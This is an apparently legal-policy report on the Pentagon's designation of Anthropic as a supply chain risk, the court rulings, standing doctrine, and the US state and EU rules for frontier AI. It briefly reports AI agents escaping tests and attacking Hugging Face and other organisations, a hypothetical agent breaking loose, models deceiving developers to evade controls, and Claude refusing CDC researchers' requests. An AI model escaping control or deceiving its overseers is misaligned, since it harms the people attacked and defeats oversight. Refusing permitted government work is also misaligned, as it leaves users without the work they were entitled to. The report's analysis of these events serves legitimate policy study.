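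The urgency finding is also open to doubt. The country was at war, and a commander can't wait for a contract lawyer if software refuses an instruction. But the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days for removing Claude, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Although the government needed time to replace a system it relied on, if it could wait that long, it probably also had time to send Anthropic the memo. Five weeks earlier, on August 18, the same court had been stricter. It held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before its listing as a Chinese military company became final. Lin relied on that decision.

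The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority cited refusals by Claude as evidence that its restrictions could obstruct government work. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Lin read the record as showing that an Anthropic executive had asked a question about the operation and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

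By September the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the deployed model. The majority still thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Notice before the decision would therefore have let Anthropic correct an error that was irrelevant under this statute. The value of a right to respond depends on what the agency has to prove. If the agency only has to show that a developer builds restrictions into its models, the developer can say little in reply, because every frontier developer does that.

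Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, arguing that Congress wrote the statute to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and that it does not reach an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The majority would presumably answer that the Secretary must still find the exclusion necessary and milder measures unavailable. That requirement is a formal limit, but Hegseth met it with the same kind of unsupported assertion that Lin rejected.

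Politics does not fully explain the split. President Trump nominated Katsas and Rao, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, nominated Henderson.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Full courts rarely grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed three important panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

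### What each procedure produced

The table compares the three interventions. It counts the days for the designation from the social media posts of February 27.

| | NSA request | Commerce letter | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | None cited publicly | Export control powers | Two procurement statutes |
| Warning | Unknown | 90 minutes | Three days to accept contract terms, but no notice of the alleged security risk |
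| Official reasons | Brief public reassurance | None by mid-July | A four-page memo, which came out in court |
| Compliance | Unknown | Complete, and wider than the letter required | The Pentagon began removing Claude |
| Time to a ruling or withdrawal | No end date known | Withdrawn after 18 days | First court order after 27 days, appeal ruling after 210 |
| Position by early December | Unclear | No restriction, and no explanation | One designation set aside, the other in force |

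Court review was slow, but it made the government explain itself. The public now has the memo, months of emails between Amodei and Michael, and a record of which claims the government defended and which it dropped. Litigation also narrowed the ban. Hegseth's post had barred military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. In court, Justice Department lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and that the section 3252 designation didn't stop them from using a general licence to write software even for the Pentagon. This information would have helped more than a hundred worried customers on the first day. The law firm Wiley lists the government's statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

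People outside the dispute also filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, civil liberties groups, trade associations, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Most supported Anthropic, while Thayer argued for the government. Nobody could file anything about the NSA's request before it leaked, or about the Commerce letter before the models went offline.

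Anthropic's partial victory had limited value because, once the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work whatever happened to the other designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government needed to win only once. The California ruling did protect Anthropic from the wider ban, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar civilian agencies from using its products. A smaller developer might not have survived the first 27 days or been able to afford two lawsuits.

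The formal route also benefited the government, because its exclusion of Claude binds every Pentagon contractor and a court has approved it. The NSA has no comparable binding measure to rely on if OpenAI changes its mind in January.

However, none of this procedure was about making AI safer. The NSA and the Commerce Department said they wanted developers to be more careful, while the Pentagon used a formal power against a company that refused to remove two of its own restrictions. Neither court decided the original disagreement, which was whether Claude is fit to choose targets. Officials with statutory power over developers can use it to press for either more caution or less.

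The appeals ruling may also make informal requests more powerful. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, the company's lawyers could reasonably advise that the threat went beyond what the law allowed. A developer that sells to the Pentagon and gets a similar threat today has to assume that at least one court would let the official carry it out, unless the full D.C. Circuit decides otherwise.

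## Who can challenge a decision in a US court

Before a federal judge considers whether the government broke the law, a plaintiff has to meet several requirements. The Constitution sets the first, standing, and the Administrative Procedure Act sets most of the others. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the designations named it. Its customers would have had a harder time, and someone who simply thinks the government is too soft on AI developers would probably have no case.

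### Injury, cause and remedy

The leading case on standing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Interior Department had dropped a rule requiring federal agencies to consult it about projects abroad that might harm endangered species, and a conservation group sued to restore it. One member, Joyce Kelly, had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt. Another, Amy Skilbred, had gone to Sri Lanka hoping to see elephants and leopards. Both intended to return, but Skilbred told lawyers she had no date in mind because Sri Lanka was at civil war.

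The Court rejected the suit. It held that a plaintiff must show three things:

1. **Injury.** The harm is concrete and personal, and has either happened or is about to.
2. **Cause.** The harm comes from what the defendant did, and not from somebody else's independent choice.
3. **Remedy.** A favourable ruling would probably put the harm right.

Kelly and Skilbred failed the first requirement because a wish to go back "some day" did not make their injury imminent. Four justices would also have rejected the suit on the third requirement, because American aid paid for less than 10% of the Sri Lankan project, which might have gone ahead unchanged without the money.

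According to the majority, a person whom the government directly regulates will rarely have trouble showing standing. Standing is "substantially more difficult" to show for someone who complains about how the government regulates, or fails to regulate, another party, because the harm depends on what that party then does.

In 2021 the Court made it harder for Congress to help such plaintiffs. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A federal statute let consumers sue over careless credit reporting. The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to third parties, according to ConstitutionUS's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The Court ruled 5-4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages, SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*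 reports. This excluded the class members whose reports had not been sent out. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had never before turned away a specific class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

The ruling still lets a person facing a serious and imminent risk ask a court to stop it, but the person can't collect damages for a risk that never materialized. If a developer's weak safeguards exposed a thousand hospitals to attack and hackers reached three, only those three would have a good claim for damages.

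### When a decision is final

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a plaintiff with standing usually also needs a final agency action to challenge. An action is final if it meets two conditions from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in 2016. The agency must have completed its decision-making, and the action must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

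People can usually challenge a written agency order addressed to them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sackett v. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, the EPA had ordered an Idaho couple to restore a wetland on their building plot and to give its staff access to the land and to records about it. The agency argued that they had to wait until it sued them, but the Court held that they could challenge the order immediately because it already imposed obligations on them.

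Guidance and warnings often fail the test for final agency action. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the second condition seems to keep guidance out of court until the agency enforces it. For this reason, courts did not review the FDA's warning letters for a long time.

The Pentagon dispute involved a more unusual decision, a social media post in which Hegseth banned military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Since no statute allowed the ban, government lawyers argued that the court should assume he hadn't meant it. In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the ban was final and that she could review it.

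On the first condition, Lin noted that the head of the department had written the post himself, in unqualified terms, and that the government had written in its brief that there was "no doubt" about his commitment to it. On the second, any company doing business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon was in breach as soon as the post went up, and the Pentagon could punish it by quietly not renewing a contract. Several law firms had warned clients about that, and the government's lawyers had refused to agree to a court order blocking the ban. Lin also pointed to an earlier case in which the D.C. Circuit treated an EPA press release as a binding rule. She reasoned that if courts refused to review actions that an official had no authority to take, the most flagrant abuses would be the safest from challenge and little would be left of judicial review.

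Lin's ruling doesn't make every official post reviewable. Hegseth had also posted that he was "directing" the department to designate Anthropic a risk. Lin said it was a close question whether that statement was final, and she didn't decide it because a formal designation followed within days. She applied the same finality test to the other agencies. Eight had issued orders to stop using Claude, and she found those final even though the government described them as IT housekeeping. Five more, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken steps toward stopping, but the record didn't show that they had reached a decision.

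By this reasoning, Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 would probably have failed the test, because he had not yet acted and was only threatening to do so that Friday unless the company gave in. An official who keeps a threat private and conditional is therefore harder to sue than one who publicly announces the result. Other courts are free to disagree with a single trial judge.

### When an agency does nothing

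In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the drugs involved, which it had never approved for that purpose, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has limited staff and has to choose its cases, much as a prosecutor does, and that it doesn't coerce anyone by declining to act.

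The presumption does not apply if the statute tells the agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether it would apply if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Neither exception is easy to use. In 2021 Texas and Louisiana sued the federal government, arguing that it was arresting too few immigrants under a statute that said it "shall" arrest certain groups. In 2023 the Court held that the states had no standing to challenge how the government enforced the law against other people.

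The wording of an AI statute affects whether a court can review a regulator's refusal to act. If the law says that a regulator "may" suspend a dangerous model, a judge has no standard for reviewing a refusal. If it says that the regulator must suspend any model that fails a named test, the judge can at least check the test result, provided someone has standing to sue.

### Suits over informal pressure

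The Supreme Court decided two cases about official pressure in 2024, and the plaintiffs had very different results.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election, and they sought an order to stop the officials. The Supreme Court held 6-3 that they lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. To get an order about the future, each plaintiff had to show that a particular platform would probably restrict that plaintiff's posts because of a particular official, and none of them could.

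In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York insurance regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the NRA's freedom of speech, because an official can't threaten one company to punish someone else's views. The NRA could name the official, the meeting, the threat and the company that gave in. But an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

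The White House's request about GPT-5.6 looks much more like *Murthy*. A business that lost early access to the model would have to show that OpenAI would have released it widely without the request, and OpenAI could truthfully say that the decision was its own. *Vullo* would help only if officials had been trying to suppress somebody's speech, and acting on a worry about hacking isn't obviously an attempt to do so. Outsiders are therefore least able to challenge government pressure when it is a polite request that leaves the company some choice, whatever the request's merits.

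### A developer ordered to withdraw a model

If an agency orders a developer to withdraw a model, the developer faces few of these problems. It has lost sales because of the order, and a court can set the order aside. The order is final for the same reason as the one in *Sackett*, and *Heckler* doesn't apply because the agency has acted.

The developer may still choose not to sue. Anthropic did not sue over the June export letter, although it was already suing the Pentagon. It needed the Commerce Department to withdraw the letter quickly, and thanked the administration for working with it. A company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has reasons to settle regardless of whether the officials were right. If it settles, an unlawful order may never reach a judge unless someone else can bring the case.

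### A customer who loses access: Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the letter and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

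Legion had a good case for standing. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to the complaint as summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and the model was built into its platform. The government might have argued that the letter covered only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to shut out Americans as well. But Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so its response was predictable. The Supreme Court had held in 2025 that fuel producers could challenge rules on carmakers when the carmakers' response was similarly predictable. In any case, the letter covered Legion's Canadian staff.

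Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exemption is old. The Administrative Conference of the United States noted in its Recommendation 91-2 that an earlier export statute had made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The current exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request the records.

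The remaining option is *ultra vires* review, from the Latin for "beyond the powers", but such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department could not put it on a trade blacklist for using forced labour, because the statute's instruction to keep the list mentioned weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court said a plaintiff must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", so an ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough. The judges compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of a football game. The D.C. Circuit had adopted the same standard days earlier in a case brought by FedEx.

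Legion claimed that the letter exceeded the export control statute, an emergency powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act. Its argument about the export control statute would have been strong under ordinary review. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or weights. The department had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department's letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, but covered foreigners from every country.

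The department could have replied that foreign developers copy American models by collecting huge numbers of their answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, though he doubted that remote use counts as an export. He pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

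A judge applying *Changji* would probably have sided with the department anyway. Changji had also relied on a pending bill, and Katsas gave it no weight. The opinion relied on a clause that lets the department take "any other action" needed to carry out the statute, and added that courts owe the executive extra deference on national security. Legion's strongest argument may have rested on a different provision, a clear prohibition of the kind the test requires, which bars the President from using the emergency powers statute to restrict "informational materials". But the letter cited the export control statute, which has no such clause, so Legion would first have had to persuade the judge that the prohibition applied.

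No judge ruled on these questions. The department withdrew the letter on June 30, and Legion had dropped its claims by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot, meaning that the court had nothing left to fix. Mootness has two relevant exceptions. When a defendant stops voluntarily, the case can continue unless the defendant makes it "absolutely clear" that the conduct won't recur, a standard that Lin applied to the agencies that had cut off Anthropic. Courts may also hear disputes that always end too soon to litigate, but only if the same plaintiff is likely to face the problem again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing this to "another company, like OpenAI" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export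 curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). His worry is fair, but it would count under the second exception only if Legion also relied on the other company's models.

Legion got its model back, though probably not because of the lawsuit. It could not get compensation under the Administrative Procedure Act for the 18 days. Whether using a model from abroad is an export is still unresolved, as it was in June, and the department can send the same letter again. War on the Rocks has published a proposal for a narrow emergency power for AI, with written findings, strict time limits and judicial review, which would close much of this gap.

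### A citizens' group that thinks the regulator is too lenient

Suppose that Congress creates an AI regulator, which lets a developer release a model even though tests suggest the model can attack water systems. A citizens' group with half a million members thinks this is reckless. An attack on the water supply could affect any of them.

The group's first difficulty is that its members have the same complaint as everybody else, and *Lujan* bars suits by people who only want the government to follow the law. The group also can't gain standing by spending money to study and criticise the regulator. The Supreme Court ruled this out in 2024, when it unanimously rejected a suit by doctors and medical associations who neither prescribed nor used the abortion drug mifepristone but thought the FDA had made it too easy to get.

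A risk of future harm is sometimes enough to let someone challenge a decision. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, because experts put the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two or more of them to get cancer because of the rule. The court has since become more sceptical of such arguments and requires both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

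This reasoning works poorly for an AI disaster. If the lenient decision added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an attack that would injure half the group's members, the expected number of injuries would be 250, about a hundred times as many as in the cancer case. But the cancer risks were spread across separate people, so the rule was more than 90% likely to hurt at least one member, while the AI decision would have a 99.9% chance of hurting nobody. A judge looking for a probable injury would therefore find the cancer case more convincing, even though its expected harm is much smaller.

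Causation is also weak, because the harm depends on a criminal who might have used another model. If the regulator did nothing, *Heckler* applies and there may be no final action to review.

| | Developer ordered to withdraw a model | Customer who loses access | Group that wants stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Lost sales | Lost use of a product | A future risk that everyone shares |
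| Cause and remedy | The order itself | Good if the developer's response was predictable | Depends on developers and attackers |
| Final action | Yes, if the order is in writing | Yes, the same order | Yes for a formal approval, usually no for inaction |
| Refusal to enforce | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Usually ends the case |
| If officials only asked | Little to challenge once it agrees | Must show the request caused the loss | Must show the same, and an injury |

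The Endangered Species Act has produced this imbalance. In *Lujan*, people who wanted more protection for animals under section 7 of the Act could not sue. Five years later, in *Bennett v. Spear*, the U.S. Supreme Court let ranchers and irrigation districts who wanted less protection for two kinds of fish sue under the same section, because they stood to lose water. Both results follow from the rules, and the ranchers' loss was real, but an official who expects lawsuits from only one side has a reason to favor that side.

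A rival developer may be best placed to challenge a regulator's leniency. If the regulator excused one company from a test that its competitors had paid for, those competitors would lose sales, which is a concrete injury. They would still have to show that the statute protects interests like theirs, and a court might say that a safety law is meant to protect the public from dangerous models, not developers from competition. The public would also be relying on a company that would drop the case once it got the same exemption.

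### What Congress could change

Congress can't abolish the injury requirement, but it can make it easier to meet. A citizen-suit clause, which lets "any person" sue over a violation, would add little. The Endangered Species Act had one, and the plaintiffs in *Lujan* still lost. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined that part of the ruling, wrote separately that Congress may define new injuries and chains of causation, as long as it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. *TransUnion* limited that power by requiring that the harm exist in the real world before Congress gives it legal status. A clause would have a much better chance if it let operators of water and power systems sue when a model had broken into their systems, or could do so according to the regulator's tests.

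Procedural rights would help the same plaintiffs. In *Lujan*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a person living beside the site of a proposed dam. That person can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would stop the dam, even if the dam won't be finished for years. If Congress required a published risk assessment before each frontier release, a water utility could sue over a missing assessment on similar terms. It would still need to show that it was particularly exposed to the model's risks, as the neighbour is to the dam's. When a model is available to everyone online, it isn't obvious who is particularly exposed, so the regulator's test results may be the best way to identify them.

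Rights to information allow more people to sue. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue the Federal Election Commission for failing to make a lobbying group disclose its finances, because the law entitled them to the information and they wanted it to help them vote. *TransUnion* left that ruling in place but rejected claims about mailings that the company had formatted wrongly because, as SCOTUSblog explained, nobody except the lead plaintiff had shown that they opened them. Some lower courts now ask what a plaintiff would have done with the missing information. A hospital choosing between two models or a researcher studying safety tests could answer easily. Suing over a right to information is probably the most secure of the options, though it would get the plaintiff a document rather than a safer model.

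A right to petition with a deadline lets people challenge an agency's failure to act. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone can ask the EPA to regulate a chemical, and the agency has 90 days to answer. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the petitioner can sue. Campaigners against fluoride in drinking water used this procedure in 2016. The EPA refused within the deadline, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the agency to respond with some form of regulation. The government appealed. The court took more than seven years to reach its decision, and the plaintiffs had standing partly because they drank the water. A similar AI petition would produce a written refusal just as quickly as the EPA's, but getting a court to overturn it would require a plaintiff who had an injury and was prepared for a long case.

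These limits apply only to federal courts. State courts can hear cases from people who haven't been personally harmed if state law allows it, so a state legislature could let any resident sue to enforce an AI safety law, which Congress can't do in federal court.

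## What AI laws give regulators, auditors and the public

New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws expressly create no private right to sue over violations, which leaves the main penalties to each state's attorney general. Illinois lawmakers added the exclusion by amendment, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

Two other laws already apply to frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

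### What the state laws require

SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before release, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

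New York and Illinois borrowed much of this. In the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all gave consistent and sufficient information. The law therefore makes an existing practice compulsory.

New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful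 human supervision, or escaping control. Most duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus an audit report with redactions; framework and audit from 2028 | A summary of the training data |
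| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | The same as New York | "Without undue delay" |
| Other reports to the regulator | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same as New York | Notice that a company is developing one of the most advanced models |
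| Who can demand information or testing | No testing power | The regulator can add reporting duties by rule, but can't test | The auditor can demand material, but the state can't test | The Commission can demand both |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
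| The company's right to be heard | In court | In court, or at a hearing for filing fines | The same as New York | At least 21 days to answer, then court review |
| What outsiders can do | Read the documents; employees have whistleblower protection | Read the documents and report incidents | Read the documents and report incidents; some employees have whistleblower protection | Complain, or report a breach in confidence |

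New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it files a statement listing its owners and contacts and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This is closer to registering a business than to getting a licence. The regulator doesn't judge the model's safety, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The main penalties are also small for the companies they target. A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in August, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum for a company of that size would be $1.95 billion. Any company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and publish a basic report, but New York and Illinois set the $1 million penalties only for large developers. A start-up could therefore release a dangerous model, fail to report an incident, and face no penalty of this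 kind.

The definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. In both states, an incident counts if it involves one of the following:

- someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

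When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the attack unless the models had also deceived it in the way the last item describes. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but another developer might not disclose a similar one. New York can close part of this gap because its law lets the regulator add reporting requirements by rule, without new legislation.

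### How an EU case would proceed

Nobody has yet completed a case over a general-purpose model, so the procedure is easiest to follow through a hypothetical case. In this example, a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent breaks into the systems of a Spanish software company.

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, starts with an informal discussion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls such discussions "a first tool of choice" and says that it will continue them, and perhaps hold more.
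2. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, from its online edition of the Act, lists what the request must contain, including its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines. Here it might ask for the test logs and the developer's risk assessment.
3. The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Article 92* of the same edition allows access to the model through technical means, including its source code.
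4. The Commission can request changes under *Article 93*, from better safeguards to the withdrawal or recall of the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.
5. If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply.
6. The Commission decides. Under *Article 101*, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its turnover, or €600 million in this case.
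7. The developer can go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Unlike the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, an EU request for information, access or changes carries a fine if the developer ignores it, even if the model turns out to be safe. An American judge checks an agency's reasons and usually sends a faulty decision back to the agency. The EU court can instead set a new fine itself, so a developer that appeals risks paying more.

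The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed rules for these cases. The Commission can get the same access to a model as the developer's own employees, and this can include the weights. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did, so that the developer can't study the tests and train the next version to pass them.

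The developer gets more information than Anthropic got from the Pentagon. It receives the findings and can see every document cited in them, with confidential information redacted. The developer also chooses a few outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally read other documents on the file without redactions, except the Commission's internal papers. They can't show the developer what they read.

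These protections are weakest in an emergency. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the company appears to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no expiry date for such a ban and no minimum time for the company to respond. The company could still challenge the ban in the EU's courts, and the Commission would need to identify an apparent violation, which the Commerce Department never did publicly in its June letter to Anthropic. But an automatic expiry date would protect developers better, for the same reasons it would with an American emergency order.

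A case can also take a long time. The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and most steps in its investigation restart that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

### How the Code of Practice gains legal weight

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most of the relevant developers have signed it. Meta has not, and xAI signed only the safety chapter (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

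Developers can be fined for breaking the Act or defying the Commission, but not for breaking the Code alone. The Code matters because the Act's duties are general. The Act requires a developer of one of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the EU, but it doesn't specify a test or a safe result. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the clause that lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. In the invented case, the developer could show that it followed the Code's risk assessment measures. A company that hadn't signed would have to persuade the Commission that its own method was good enough.

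This gives the Code some of the force of a rule, though less than a European standard will have. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the law unless the Commission proves otherwise, but one that follows the Code can only use that to argue that it complies.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments a company made under the Code. The Act doesn't specify whether this should lower or raise the fine. A developer that mostly kept its commitments could reasonably ask for a reduction, while one that advertised its signature but ignored the commitments might be fined more.

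A developer can also make a new promise during a case. If it offered to run all dangerous tests on machines with no internet connection, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case. If the developer later connected one of those machines to the internet, the Commission could reopen the case. The FTC got comparable power over Facebook's privacy promises only after a deception case and a settlement.

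New York and Illinois enforce developers' promises more directly. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, whether or not it deceived anyone. However, the developer writes the framework, and the law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects it must cover, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights. A developer can therefore make a commitment almost impossible to break by writing "we will consider further measures" instead of "we will not release a model that passes this threshold". It may also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

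### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*).

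The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This approach is close to the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

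Any such case will raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The text gives the Commission some support, because Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, but the Act also has exemptions for research. Under the official's view, the rules wouldn't cover a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory until it got out and affected the EU market. New York and Illinois are stricter on this point, since large developers there must report on the risks of using models internally.

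If proceedings open in December, they will begin about five months after the July attack. The Commission has moved faster than a contested American rulemaking, but its formal procedure still lags well behind the technology, which is a good reason to keep the informal discussions going.

The EU AI Office may also be short of staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people there work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it.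 The same article notes that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, so developers have reason to take the threat of a fine seriously.

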